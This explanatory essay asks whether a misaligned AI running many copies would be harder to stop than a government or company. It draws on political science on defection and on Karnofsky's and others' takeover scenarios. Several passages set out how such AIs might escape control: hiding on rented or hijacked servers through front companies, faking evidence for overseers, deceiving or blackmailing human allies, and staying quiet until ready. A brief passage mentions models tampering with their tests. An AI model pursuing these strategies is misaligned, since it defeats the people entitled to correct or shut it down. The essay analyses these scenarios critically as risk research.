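# Why an advanced AI could be harder to stop than a corporation or a government

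## How states and companies are stopped

A state or a large company can outlast every person in it, because someone else usually takes over when a minister dies or a manager resigns. But governments still fall and companies still collapse, often because people they relied on stopped working for them. Some writers on AI safety, the study of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious harm and how to prevent it, argue that a very capable AI running on many computers at once would not rely on people in this way and would therefore be harder to stop than any government or firm. This argument is disputed, and it depends on an accurate account of what brings governments and firms down.

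Governments act through people. A president who wants a crowd off the streets needs an officer to pass on the order, soldiers to carry it out and clerks to pay the soldiers. Any of them may refuse, desert or change sides, which political scientists call defection.

### Power as cooperation

Around 1552, the French judge Étienne de La Boétie argued in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* that a ruler's power consists of other people's cooperation. A tyrant has only one man's strength, he wrote, and whole nations obey him because they lend him theirs. They can therefore bring him down without fighting, by refusing to serve him. La Boétie thought this seldom happens because the first generation under a tyrant submits to force, and those born later obey from habit, having known nothing else. Others obey because they profit from the tyranny. By his account, five or six men have the tyrant's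 ear, six hundred profit under the six, and six thousand profit under the six hundred.

Two centuries later, David Hume gave the argument its most famous form. He wrote in *Of the First Principles of Government* that force is always on the side of the governed, so "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion". He applied this to despots too. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to win over his own guards because he had no other army to force them to obey.

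In the twentieth century the American political scientist Gene Sharp turned the idea into a practical theory of resistance. He argued in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* that a ruler must direct other people's behaviour, draw on human and material resources, punish the disobedient and run a bureaucracy. Each of these tasks requires help that some group can withhold, and Sharp catalogued 198 methods of nonviolent action for doing so.

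Sharp's account leaves open whose help matters, since no ruler needs everyone's. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues addressed that question in 2003 with selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone with at least a nominal say in who rules, such as the voters in a democracy or the party members in a one-party state. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. In a dictatorship it may be a few hundred generals, officials and businessmen. The ruler keeps their support with private rewards, such as contracts and posts, or with public goods that everyone enjoys, such as roads and honest courts. Private rewards are cheaper when the coalition is small but don't work when it numbers in the millions.

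The theory also explains why small coalitions can be so loyal. A general who stays loyal can count on *z*, the private rewards that each coalition member receives in a year. If he helps a challenger into power, he gets whatever the challenger offers for his help. But the challenger can then rebuild the coalition from anyone in the selectorate, and the general's chance of a place in it is roughly *W*/*S*, where *W* is the size of the winning coalition and *S* is the size of the selectorate. By defecting he gives up, on average, *z*(1 − *W*/*S*) in each later year. That is 99.9 per cent of his rewards if the coalition has a thousand members and the selectorate a million, and half of them if a ruler needs the support of half the selectorate.

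But his loyalty is conditional, and a ruler who can no longer pay, or who looks too ill to keep paying, may lose it. In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) used leaders' health, among other things, to estimate the risks of coup and revolution. They argue that leaders liberalise when they fear the masses more and tighten the system when they fear insiders more.

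### How dictators lose office

Insiders have overthrown far more authoritarian leaders than anyone else has. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik identified 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by unconstitutional means, which excludes natural deaths, elections and hereditary successions. He could establish how 303 of them lost power. Regime insiders, meaning people from the dictator's own circle, the government or the security forces, removed 205, a little over two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 leaders stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed the other 16.

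The categories overlap more than the count shows. Svolik's own example of a leader removed by a popular uprising is Nicolae Ceauşescu of Romania, whose government called a rally in Bucharest in December 1989. The crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. Protest then spread across the country, and the army refused to go on using force against the population, which left Ceauşescu with no way to stay in power. Within three days he was under arrest, and he and his wife were executed after a summary military trial.

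A dictator can sometimes become too powerful for his allies to remove. In Svolik's analysis, they can restrain him only by threatening to replace him. Because they cannot be sure that a rebellion would succeed, they sometimes let him take more power without resisting. A ruler who does this several times becomes an "established autocrat", whom his circle can no longer credibly threaten. The standard example is Stalin after the purges, who remained in power until he died of a stroke. Saddam Hussein was overthrown by a foreign army and Muammar Qaddafi by an uprising. All three still needed a great many people to obey them, but they had made it very hard for those people to act together.

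### Resistance from below

The best-known evidence on mass resistance comes from Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), which compares 323 violent and mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all of them sought to end a regime, expel an occupier or secede. Stephan and Chenoweth counted a campaign as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time, and violent ones 26 per cent.

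Stephan and Chenoweth report that the odds of success for nonviolent campaigns were forty-six times higher when the security forces defected. They counted defection only when there was a large, systematic breakdown in the execution of orders. Leaving partial successes aside, a campaign with one chance in ten of succeeding would have about five chances in six if the soldiers defected. Among violent campaigns, defection had no significant effect on success. They had also expected nonviolent methods to produce more defections, but their test did not support this.

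The figure of forty-six calls for some caution. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded whether defections had happened by the end of a campaign, but not when, and soldiers also desert governments that are already losing. They acknowledge that their design cannot establish causes, and that their data omit campaigns that were crushed early, which inflates the success rate of nonviolence. Still, the association is large, and it fits Svolik's count, in which the people with the most direct control of armed force carried out most of the removals.

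The case study of East Timor shows a limit of the theory that rulers depend on people's cooperation. Indonesia invaded in 1975, and by 1980 its army had destroyed the armed resistance and caused the deaths of nearly a third of the population. Indonesia's rulers wanted the territory and needed little from the Timorese, so the Timorese alone could not hurt them much by refusing to cooperate. They gained leverage, the ability to make a ruler worse off, largely through people whose support those rulers did need. From 1988 activists in a clandestine movement studied at Indonesian universities, worked with the Indonesian opposition and lobbied foreign governments. After President Suharto fell in 1998 his successor, under heavy international pressure, agreed to a referendum, and almost 80 per cent of voters chose independence.

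Campaigns have since succeeded less often. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) extended the data to 2019 and found nearly the same long-run averages, 51 per cent for nonviolent campaigns and 26 per cent for violent ones. But the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had fallen from about 65 per cent in the 1990s to less than 34 per cent from 2010, and that of violent campaigns had fallen to 8 per cent. Chenoweth granted that governments may have learned to infiltrate and divide movements, but mostly blamed the movements. Their average peak participation had fallen from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent. They relied more on street demonstrations and less on strikes, organised online where the police could watch them, and more often had a violent fringe.

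Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Only a Moment in Time*, go further and doubt that the relationship was ever stable. Their statistical model lets the effect of protest vary from 1900 to 2019. Mass mobilisation made a transition to democracy more likely only from the early 1980s until about 2011. Earlier protests helped topple rulers, but democracy did not reliably follow. In Ethiopia in 1974, for example, a military dictatorship replaced the emperor. Since the Arab Spring, protest has had no systematic link even to the fall of regimes, and rulers appear less sensitive to defection among the elite. Rudolfsen and Dahl (2026), in *Mass Protests That Led to Regime Change Had Their Heyday*, report that the trends Chenoweth uses as explanations, in campaign size, diversity, leadership and repression, do not match the rise and fall in protest's effect. They call their measures crude and say they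 do not know the cause.

These data stop in 2019. In October 2025, protests drove Madagascar's president out of the country, and Chenoweth and Cebul's *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (2026) describes a wave of youth-led uprisings that brought down some governments and met crackdowns elsewhere. Protesters now find it harder to remove autocrats, but they still sometimes succeed.

### Why people wait for one another

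Many rulers last even though they depend on so many people. Dictatorships still governed roughly 40 per cent of the world's nations when Geddes, Wright and Frantz wrote *How Dictatorships Work*. Some subjects support the regime because they profit from it or believe in it. But even a government that nearly everyone wants gone can survive, because revolt is a coordination problem in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do.

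Suppose an officer would gain *b* by joining a revolt that succeeds, lose *c* (his freedom or his life) by joining one that fails, and neither gain nor lose by staying out. If the probability of success is *p*, he should join only if *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means that *p* must exceed *c*/(*b* + *c*). If the loss is nine times as large as the gain, he has to be more than 90 per cent sure that the revolt will succeed. But *p* depends mainly on how many others join, and each of them faces the same decision.

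The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a change in one person's willingness to join can determine whether a whole crowd riots. In his example, a hundred people are in a square. The first will riot unprompted, the second will join once one person is rioting, the third once two are, and so on, so all hundred end up rioting. If the second person is replaced by someone who waits for two others, the first riots alone, although opinion in the square has hardly changed. An observer would call the first crowd revolutionary and wrongly conclude that the second was content.

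Much of what autocrats do can be understood as an attempt to change *p* and *c*. Censors and informers stop people from finding out how many others share their view. Ceauşescu's rally had the opposite effect, because everyone in the square could hear everyone else. Rival security services watch each other, so a colonel who sounds out a colleague risks his life. Trust also helps people act together. *Why do people protest?* (Dolan 2026) describes a review of six decades of research, which found that social connections and political interest drive participation in protest more than grievance or anger does.

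### Companies

A company is easier to bring down than a state because it is subject to a state's authority. Courts can fine it, freeze its accounts or order its liquidation, and officials will enforce the order. Creditors can force it into bankruptcy, and sometimes they only need to stop lending. A bank that funds itself with short-term loans can fail within days if lenders stop renewing them. Employees can resign, strike or tell the authorities what they know. Two employees of Theranos, an American blood-testing company once valued at about $9 billion, took their doubts about its machines to regulators and a journalist. The company closed in 2018.

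These pressures tend to reinforce each other. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with about 85,000 staff, when American prosecutors charged it in March 2002 with obstructing justice by shredding documents about its client Enron. Clients left, and then partners did too. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

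Strikes fail when the employer can replace the strikers. In August 1981, some 13,000 American air traffic controllers walked out. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them and kept a reduced service running with supervisors, military controllers and those who had stayed at work. The strikers' skills took years to learn, but the government could still manage without them. Soldiers and officials who refused to work would lose leverage in the same way if rulers could replace them with AI.

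### The OpenAI board crisis

In November 2023, defection settled a struggle for control of OpenAI, a leading AI company and the developer of ChatGPT. Unusually, a nonprofit's board controlled the business, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and gave the public little further explanation. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned as the company's president the same day.

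Nobody seriously disputed the directors' legal power to do this. Over the weekend they appointed an interim chief executive, Mira Murati, who turned out to want Altman back, and then replaced her with Emmett Shear. On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. One signer was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors left the board.

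The officer's calculation also explains why OpenAI's employees signed so quickly. Microsoft had promised jobs to anyone who came, which brought *c* close to zero, and *p* rose by the hour because everyone could see the number of signatures growing. Many employees also stood to lose money, because the dismissal had put in doubt a share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors could have held out and kept all their formal powers, but the company would have had almost no staff.

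In this case, the staff's power to stop an organisation by defecting rescued an executive they were loyal to from the people whose job was to oversee him. That power would have worked as well for a better or a worse cause. The staff could not lawfully have taken OpenAI's technology with them.

### Models, weights and copies

That technology consists chiefly of AI models. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, computers, not engineers, set the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the program does well at whatever the developer is scoring, such as predicting the next word of a text or completing a piece of work. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough suitable hardware can run the model. If all of OpenAI's staff had left that Tuesday, the models would have answered questions on Wednesday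 as before, as long as someone kept the computers running.

A developer can run many copies of a model from the same weights at once, each on a different task, and shutting one down does not affect the others or the weights. When a ministry loses an official, it has to find a replacement, who needs time to learn the job and may have moral objections to it, whereas a new copy of a model starts with the same abilities and inclinations as the one it replaces.

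A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including planning, persuasion and scientific research. An AI is misaligned if it has goals that conflict with what its developers, or people in general, want. Training can produce such goals by accident, because it rewards results. A model that earns high scores when its programs pass a set of tests may have learned to write good programs or to tamper with the tests, and the developer cannot tell which from the scores alone. An AI has a "goal" in this sense if it acts fairly consistently to bring something about, whether or not it has feelings or consciousness.

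## The argument that an advanced AI cannot be killed or overthrown

A misaligned AI running many copies could put them into jobs for which a ruler or a chief executive has to find people. Some writers conclude that nobody could kill or overthrow such an AI. At its strongest, the argument has five premises:

1. Governments and companies act only through people.
2. Those people can defect, and if enough of them do, the government or company falls.
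3. An AI running many copies does for itself the work that a government or company needs people for.
4. The copies don't defect, because they run from the same weights and so have the same goals.
5. The loss of any one machine doesn't end the AI, because other machines hold more copies and the weights.

If all five premises are true, the AI lacks the weakness that brought down most of the dictators in Svolik's count, and no assassin can kill it with one shot. The history of coups, strikes and uprisings supports the first two, so the dispute is mostly about the other three.

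The argument needs both premise 3 and premise 4. If an AI needed human technicians to keep the electricity on, they could refuse, even if all its copies were perfectly loyal. An AI that didn't need people could still fall from power if its copies turned against each other.

Premise 5 is true of almost any program that runs on more than one computer, but it doesn't establish that nobody could kill the AI. An AI could survive the loss of any one machine and still be killed by the loss of all of them. The argument also needs the premise that nobody could reach every machine and every saved file of weights before the AI made more copies.

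### Killing and overthrowing

Killing an AI means ending every running copy and destroying all weights that anyone could use to restart it. Overthrowing it means taking away its power by getting those who carry out its will to stop. For human rulers, one often happens without the other. Stalin died in office, and many deposed dictators have lived on in exile.

Killing an AI and overthrowing it could also be different things. Suppose an AI has copied itself onto rented computers and controls nothing else. It has no power to lose yet, so stopping it depends on whether people can find and delete it. Now suppose an AI governs a country through human officials and soldiers. It could lose power in an afternoon if they stopped obeying, even with its weights intact on a thousand disks. Premises 3 and 4 are about overthrowing an AI, and premise 5 is about killing one.

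Saying that an AI cannot be stopped is a much stronger claim than saying it would be harder to stop. An AI that survived nine out of ten shutdown attempts would be harder to stop than most companies, but a determined government would eventually succeed. One of the bluntest recent statements about killing an AI is *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to wipe out humanity. It argues that a smarter-than-human AI would hide its plans until it could escape. By the time its operators noticed, it might be running in a hostile state's data centre, or as smaller, more efficient copies on stolen computers. The supplement adds that companies are reluctant to switch off systems that earn their revenue.

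Others regard the outcome as unsettled. A review of the book in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, including whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), AI companies are building systems to detect and halt rogue AI, meaning AI that acts against the wishes of everyone entitled to direct it, but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. This uncertainty doesn't support the claim that an advanced AI cannot be stopped, though it is compatible with the claim that one would be harder to stop than a corporation or a government.

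### The immortal dictator and the singleton

Elon Musk gave the argument its best-known slogan, "an immortal dictator", in the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* Ducharme's *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again* (2018) reported on the film when it came out, and Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'* quotes the remark at greater length. Musk said that an evil human dictator is at least going to die, but an AI never would, and nobody could escape it. Just before this, he warned that one company or a small group of people could take over the world with a superintelligence, so he was worried about human rulers as well.

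None of the dictators in Svolik's count died a natural death in office, so immortality alone would not have kept them in power. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists war, resistance and failed succession plans as the typical ways totalitarian states end. A ruler who never aged would avoid the succession problem, but invaders or his own guards could still overthrow him. Musk's conclusion follows only if the AI also has guards who never turn on it.

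The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its territory, such as taxation. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom thought a singleton might be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one could prevent arms races and other disasters that arise when no one is in overall charge.

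A bad singleton would be worse than a bad state because the usual remedies for bad government come from outside. A badly run state falls behind its rivals, which may invade it. Its people can emigrate, or see a better society next door and demand the same. A singleton would have no rivals or other societies outside it, so none of these remedies would work. Bostrom added that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge.

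By definition, then, nobody can overthrow a singleton, but this doesn't show that an AI would become one. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind, partly because human societies have grown from bands into nation states and international bodies. That trend is weak evidence about whether a particular AI could overcome the armies and governments that exist when it is built.

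### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to show how AIs no cleverer than a person could defeat humanity. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes in 2022, he set aside why AIs might turn on humanity and asked what would happen if they did so together. He defined "defeat" as killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

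The usual argument at the time relied on superintelligence. An AI would design a still better AI, break into computers around the world, manipulate people and invent weapons that no army could resist. Karnofsky thought this was possible but unnecessary. He imagined an enormous number of AIs without bodies, each able to do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do.

Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it for a year, so whoever has the hardware to train a model can afterwards use it to run a great many copies. To calculate the number, Karnofsky took estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed that AI of this kind would arrive around 2036. He supposed that training it would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ a second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy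 for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is the same as running about 300 million copies for one year.

Karnofsky's "several hundred million" AI copies would be more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the United States' armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and learn to run on less of it, which might bring their number into the billions. He suggested imagining a comparable population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation on Earth using only the internet.

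In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that one could make the whole case for extreme concern while "assuming that AI will never be smarter than a human". This makes the argument harder to dismiss, because many people doubt that superintelligence is possible or would be as powerful as predicted.

But having many copies helps an AI only if they act together, which Karnofsky assumed. He mentioned in a footnote that they could open email accounts and write to each other, but being able to communicate doesn't mean they would agree. He also considered the objection that AIs belonging to different companies and governments would restrain each other. He replied that a balance of power doesn't help if the AIs on every side are willing to cooperate against people. Such cooperation would require more than loyalty between copies of one model, because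 rival developers' models have different weights and may have different goals.

### How many copies a developer can run

Karnofsky's figures are now mainly of historical interest, because they assume a training run far larger than anyone could carry out in 2022 or can today. *Counting AGIs*, a November 2024 survey of how many human-level AIs a developer could run, projected that the largest training run of 2026 would take about 10²⁷ operations, a thousandth of what he assumed.

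Later estimates are based on existing hardware. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025), the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" with the chips it already had, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff.

Epoch AI reached its figure of 7 million by combining two estimates, both based on the roughly 19 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) that OpenAI's models were producing each day. Someone who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so the models' output matched the thinking of about 80 million people. But GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what takes a programmer a working day, and at that rate the same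 output would do the work of 2.4 to 24 million workers. Karnofsky's assumption about the computing power needed to run a copy would give just over a million on the same hardware.

These workers exist only for tasks that AI can already do. Epoch AI warned that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million people, because people can do many things that its models could not have done with any amount of computation.

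OpenAI's hardware has grown quickly since. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The October estimate had assumed 480,000 for running models. If the number of AI workers rises in step with the number of chips, OpenAI could have had about 25 million of them by the end of 2025 by using every chip to run them. Its hardware had quadrupled in each of the previous two years, and another quadrupling would allow 100 million by the end of 2026. That would be a third of Karnofsky's number, ten years before his date, though he was counting AIs that could do any remote job.

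Forecasts of how many AIs could be running in the next few years vary widely. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 per cent of its hardware. *Counting AGIs* gives a range from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions, and its estimates depend heavily on the models' efficiency. One of its methods gives more than 20 million human-equivalents in 2030, but only about 21,000 if doing the same work takes an AI a thousand times as much computation as assumed.

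In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He thought this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, though he rejected the view that training will inevitably lead AIs to choose it. He wrote that the best counterargument is that the geniuses would have no bodies. He replied that they could take over existing robots, such as self-driving cars, and build more. He also doubted that they would need bodies, since people already do a great deal for others they have never met. That is true, but an AI that relied on people could lose its power if they stopped cooperating, as any other ruler could.

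### Property safe from shutdown

A hundred million AI copies in a few data centres would be easy to find. Karnofsky granted that if everyone could see what the AIs were doing, people could drastically reduce their numbers by attacking or shutting down the few areas with most of the servers. He thought this would make the AIs' task harder, but he took little comfort from it because they would prepare for it. They would need what he called an "AI headquarters", where they could run servers, build military equipment and make plans without anyone switching them off.

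AIs might get a headquarters with human help. They could win allies by deceiving or blackmailing them, or by honestly promising to treat them well after a takeover. The allies would buy property and rent servers in their own names, with money the AIs had shown them how to make. On paper the headquarters would belong to ordinary people or companies, so the authorities would have little reason to look inside.

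The AIs might also stay where they were. Karnofsky thought that security holes in computer systems are common, and that AIs working for a company could use them to fake evidence of what they were doing. To the company, its AIs would appear to be working on profitable projects while they used its servers for projects of their own. If AIs already operated many drones and other weapons, they could defend territory openly or persuade a government to protect them. They could also threaten political leaders or the heads of AI companies to help with any of these plans.

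Until they had such a place, the AIs would mostly behave themselves. A few would be caught misbehaving, but the world would go on using the rest. Karnofsky compared the AIs to people planning a revolution, who avoid isolated attacks and wait until they can act together. Copies with the same weights might predict one another much more easily than human rebels can.

Once the AIs had a headquarters, people might hesitate to attack it for fear of retaliation, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. People might also be unsure how dangerous the AIs were. The AIs could spread over several sites, some underground and some hidden on other people's machines.

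Karnofsky also considered a world in which people deliberately ran only a few human-level AIs. He thought this might be more dangerous in some ways, because an AI that escaped could use a great deal of idle or rentable hardware. It could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some allies and grow from there. To outsiders, this might look like a group of people renting servers to trade on the stock market. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that the developers of the most advanced models probably don't use most of the world's AI computing power.

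He called all this speculative and said that his argument didn't depend on any one route. But most of the routes rely on people. An accomplice can confess, a landlord can call the police and a friendly government can withdraw its support. The AI would have the weakness that premises 1 and 2 attribute to organisations until it became what Cotra calls self-sufficient, with enough machinery to maintain and expand itself without human labour.

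### A junta, a company and an AI

The premises are easier to judge when applied to three examples facing the same misfortunes: a junta of five generals with an army of 100,000, a company with 5,000 employees, and a rogue AI that rents 10,000 servers in five data centres through front companies. If each server is as powerful as eight H100s, the AI has the equivalent of 80,000 H100s. At about fifteen digital workers per chip, the ratio in Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate, it can run a little over a million copies of itself.

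| Misfortune | Junta | Company | AI on ten thousand servers | Premise that carries the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's death | Another general takes over, or the generals fight over who will | The board appoints a successor | No copy is indispensable, and the others carry on | 5: losing one machine doesn't end it |
| Walkout | The junta falls if enough soldiers stop obeying | Work stops unless the company can replace its staff | The copies carry on, but the data centres' human staff can leave | 3: it does its own work |
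| Leak | An officer reveals a crime or a secret plan | An employee goes to a regulator or a journalist | A copy, or a person it has hired, reveals where it is | 4: copies don't defect |
| Sabotage | Soldiers disable weapons or misdirect orders | An employee deletes data or damages equipment | A technician wrecks a server room, and the others keep running | 5: losing one machine doesn't end it |
| Loss of funds | Soldiers and supporters go unpaid and look for another patron | Creditors force it into bankruptcy | The copies need no wages, but the data centres cut off a tenant that doesn't pay | 3: it does its own work |
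| Outside force | A foreign army removes the generals | Police close the offices and courts seize the assets | Police or soldiers raid every site they can find | 5, strengthened: nobody can reach every machine |

The AI never has to replace a dead leader. This gives it a small advantage over a company, since a competent board can replace a chief executive in a few weeks, and a larger one over a junta, whose generals may go to war over who succeeds a dead colleague.

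An advanced AI would gain its largest advantage over a corporation or a government by using copies of itself in place of people who could walk out. A million copies that never strike would be more useful to it than an army is to a junta, whose generals have to worry that their colonels are plotting against them. The AI would still depend on the people who replace failed parts and keep the cooling running in the data centres. They don't know they are working for an AI, so they have no reason to walk out until someone tells them.

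They could find out through a leak. A leak needs only one informer, while a walkout does damage only if many people join, so premise 4 has to hold almost without exception. If each of a million copies independently had a one-in-a-million chance of giving the AI away in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be about 63 per cent. Copies of the same model are unlikely to be independent, and might all stay silent or all confess in the same circumstances. The people who run the AI's front companies are not alike in this way, so any one of them could talk even if the others stayed silent.

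The AI would lose about a fifth of its servers to sabotage inside one data centre. It could keep running on the rest as long as they also held the weights. Damage that spread through software could be much worse, because a flaw that disables one copy may disable all of them. An army is safer in this respect because its soldiers differ from one another, so no single trick works on all 100,000 of them.

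The AI is as vulnerable as the company to running out of money. Dean put the full cost of owning one H100's worth of computing in 2026 at about $20,000, so these servers represent about $1.6 billion of equipment. By his figures they would draw 56 megawatts, enough for more than 40,000 American homes. The people who run the data centres and electricity companies can refuse to supply a customer who falls behind on payments. The AI would have to earn the money, steal it, or move to hardware that it controlled.

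An AI's ability to survive an outside attack depends much more on how many sites its servers are spread across than on how many servers it has. If raids on the five data centres each had a 99 per cent chance of success, independently of one another, all five would succeed about 95 per cent of the time. If the same servers were spread over a thousand sites, the chance of every raid succeeding would be about one in 23,000. Real raids would not be independent, because a cloud company can cut off all of a customer's machines from one office. And if a single site with ten servers survived, the AI would survive but lose 99.9 per cent of its workforce.

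## What the argument adds to the standard case for loss of control

The five premises describe an AI that is already acting against people, and none of them gives a reason to expect that one would. Most writers who fear loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or stop an AI system, arrive there by a longer chain of reasoning:

1. Developers build AI systems that can plan and act in the world with great skill.
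2. These systems pursue goals.
3. Some of the goals are misaligned.
4. Systems with misaligned goals seek power and resist correction, because both help them reach their goals.
5. People cannot recover control.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split a similar case into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. He gave 65 per cent to it being possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070, 80 per cent to there being strong incentives to build them, and 40 per cent to aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned ones that still looked attractive to deploy. He gave 65 per cent to some misaligned systems seeking power over people in high-impact ways, 40 per cent to this growing into the disempowerment of all humanity, and 95 per cent to that being an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5 per cent.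 In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

The argument about killing and overthrowing affects only one of these numbers, the 40 per cent for the disempowerment of all humanity. If the argument succeeded completely, that 40 would become 100, and Carlsmith's original total would rise from about 5 per cent to about 13. If people could be certain of stopping any AI that sought power over them, the total would be zero, whatever its goals were.

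Because the argument does not depend on the AI's motives, it applies equally to an AI that obeys a bad master. Suppose a general commands a million AI copies that want nothing for themselves and carry out every order. They do the work that once required soldiers and clerks, and they don't defect, so nobody can bring him down by refusing to serve. The general could order the AI to stop, but the people he rules could not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, lists deliberate human instruction alongside misalignment as a reason an AI might undermine control.

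### Intelligence and independence

People might fail to recover control because the AI is much cleverer than they are, or because it doesn't need them. Writers often treat these two explanations as one, although they depend on different facts.

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly base their case on an AI's superior intelligence. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) repeats their comparison with Stockfish, a chess program. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat a human player without being able to predict its moves, and Yudkowsky and Soares think we can predict in the same way that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. But chess players start with equal pieces, and neither can switch the other off. An AI would start without an army, on computers its opponents own, and would have to use its intelligence to gain money, allies or weapons before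 they noticed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against taking exceptional performance on a cognitive task as evidence of a complete pathway to extinction, and argue that each step on that pathway needs its own evidence.

However, a sufficiently clever AI could rule while still depending on people. It could work through human officials and soldiers, as dictators do, if it were so persuasive that they never wanted to defect or so deceptive that they never learned they were serving it.

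An AI that didn't need people could be hard to stop even if its abilities were ordinary. Karnofsky's argument on Cold Takes requires only human-like skills and a population of AI copies comparable to humanity's. The copies would have to stay united, and they would need machines to do the physical work of keeping their computers running. Building those machines takes time, and people might notice power stations and robot factories going up but not an AI becoming better at persuasion.

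Yudkowsky and Soares also combine the two arguments. They think an AI no smarter than a "moderately genius human" would win because it would think faster, never rest, and be able to copy itself almost at once, while a human takes about twenty years to grow up.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe what they call a simple path to catastrophe. An AI takes over humanoid robots, uses them to spread biological weapons, and then rebuilds the world's infrastructure under its own control over periods much longer than a human life. This path is less simple than it looks, because the AI would need a good deal of independence before the attack. If it cripples humanity before its robots can run power stations and repair data centres, it loses its own electricity.

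### Would an AI seek power?

Neither route matters unless some AI, or whoever controls it, is trying to take power. The usual reason for expecting AIs to try is instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate goals are useful for reaching almost any final goal. Steve Omohundro proposed it in 2008 and Bostrom developed it in 2012. A robot can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if its only goal is to fetch coffee. Money, computing power and information also help with most goals. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips also has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal.

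Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes it in a form strong enough to support the standard case. He accepts that power would help with many goals, but argues that an agent with those goals won't necessarily pursue power, because agents usually want several things at once. Money would help Thorstad, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The standard case requires the even stronger claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

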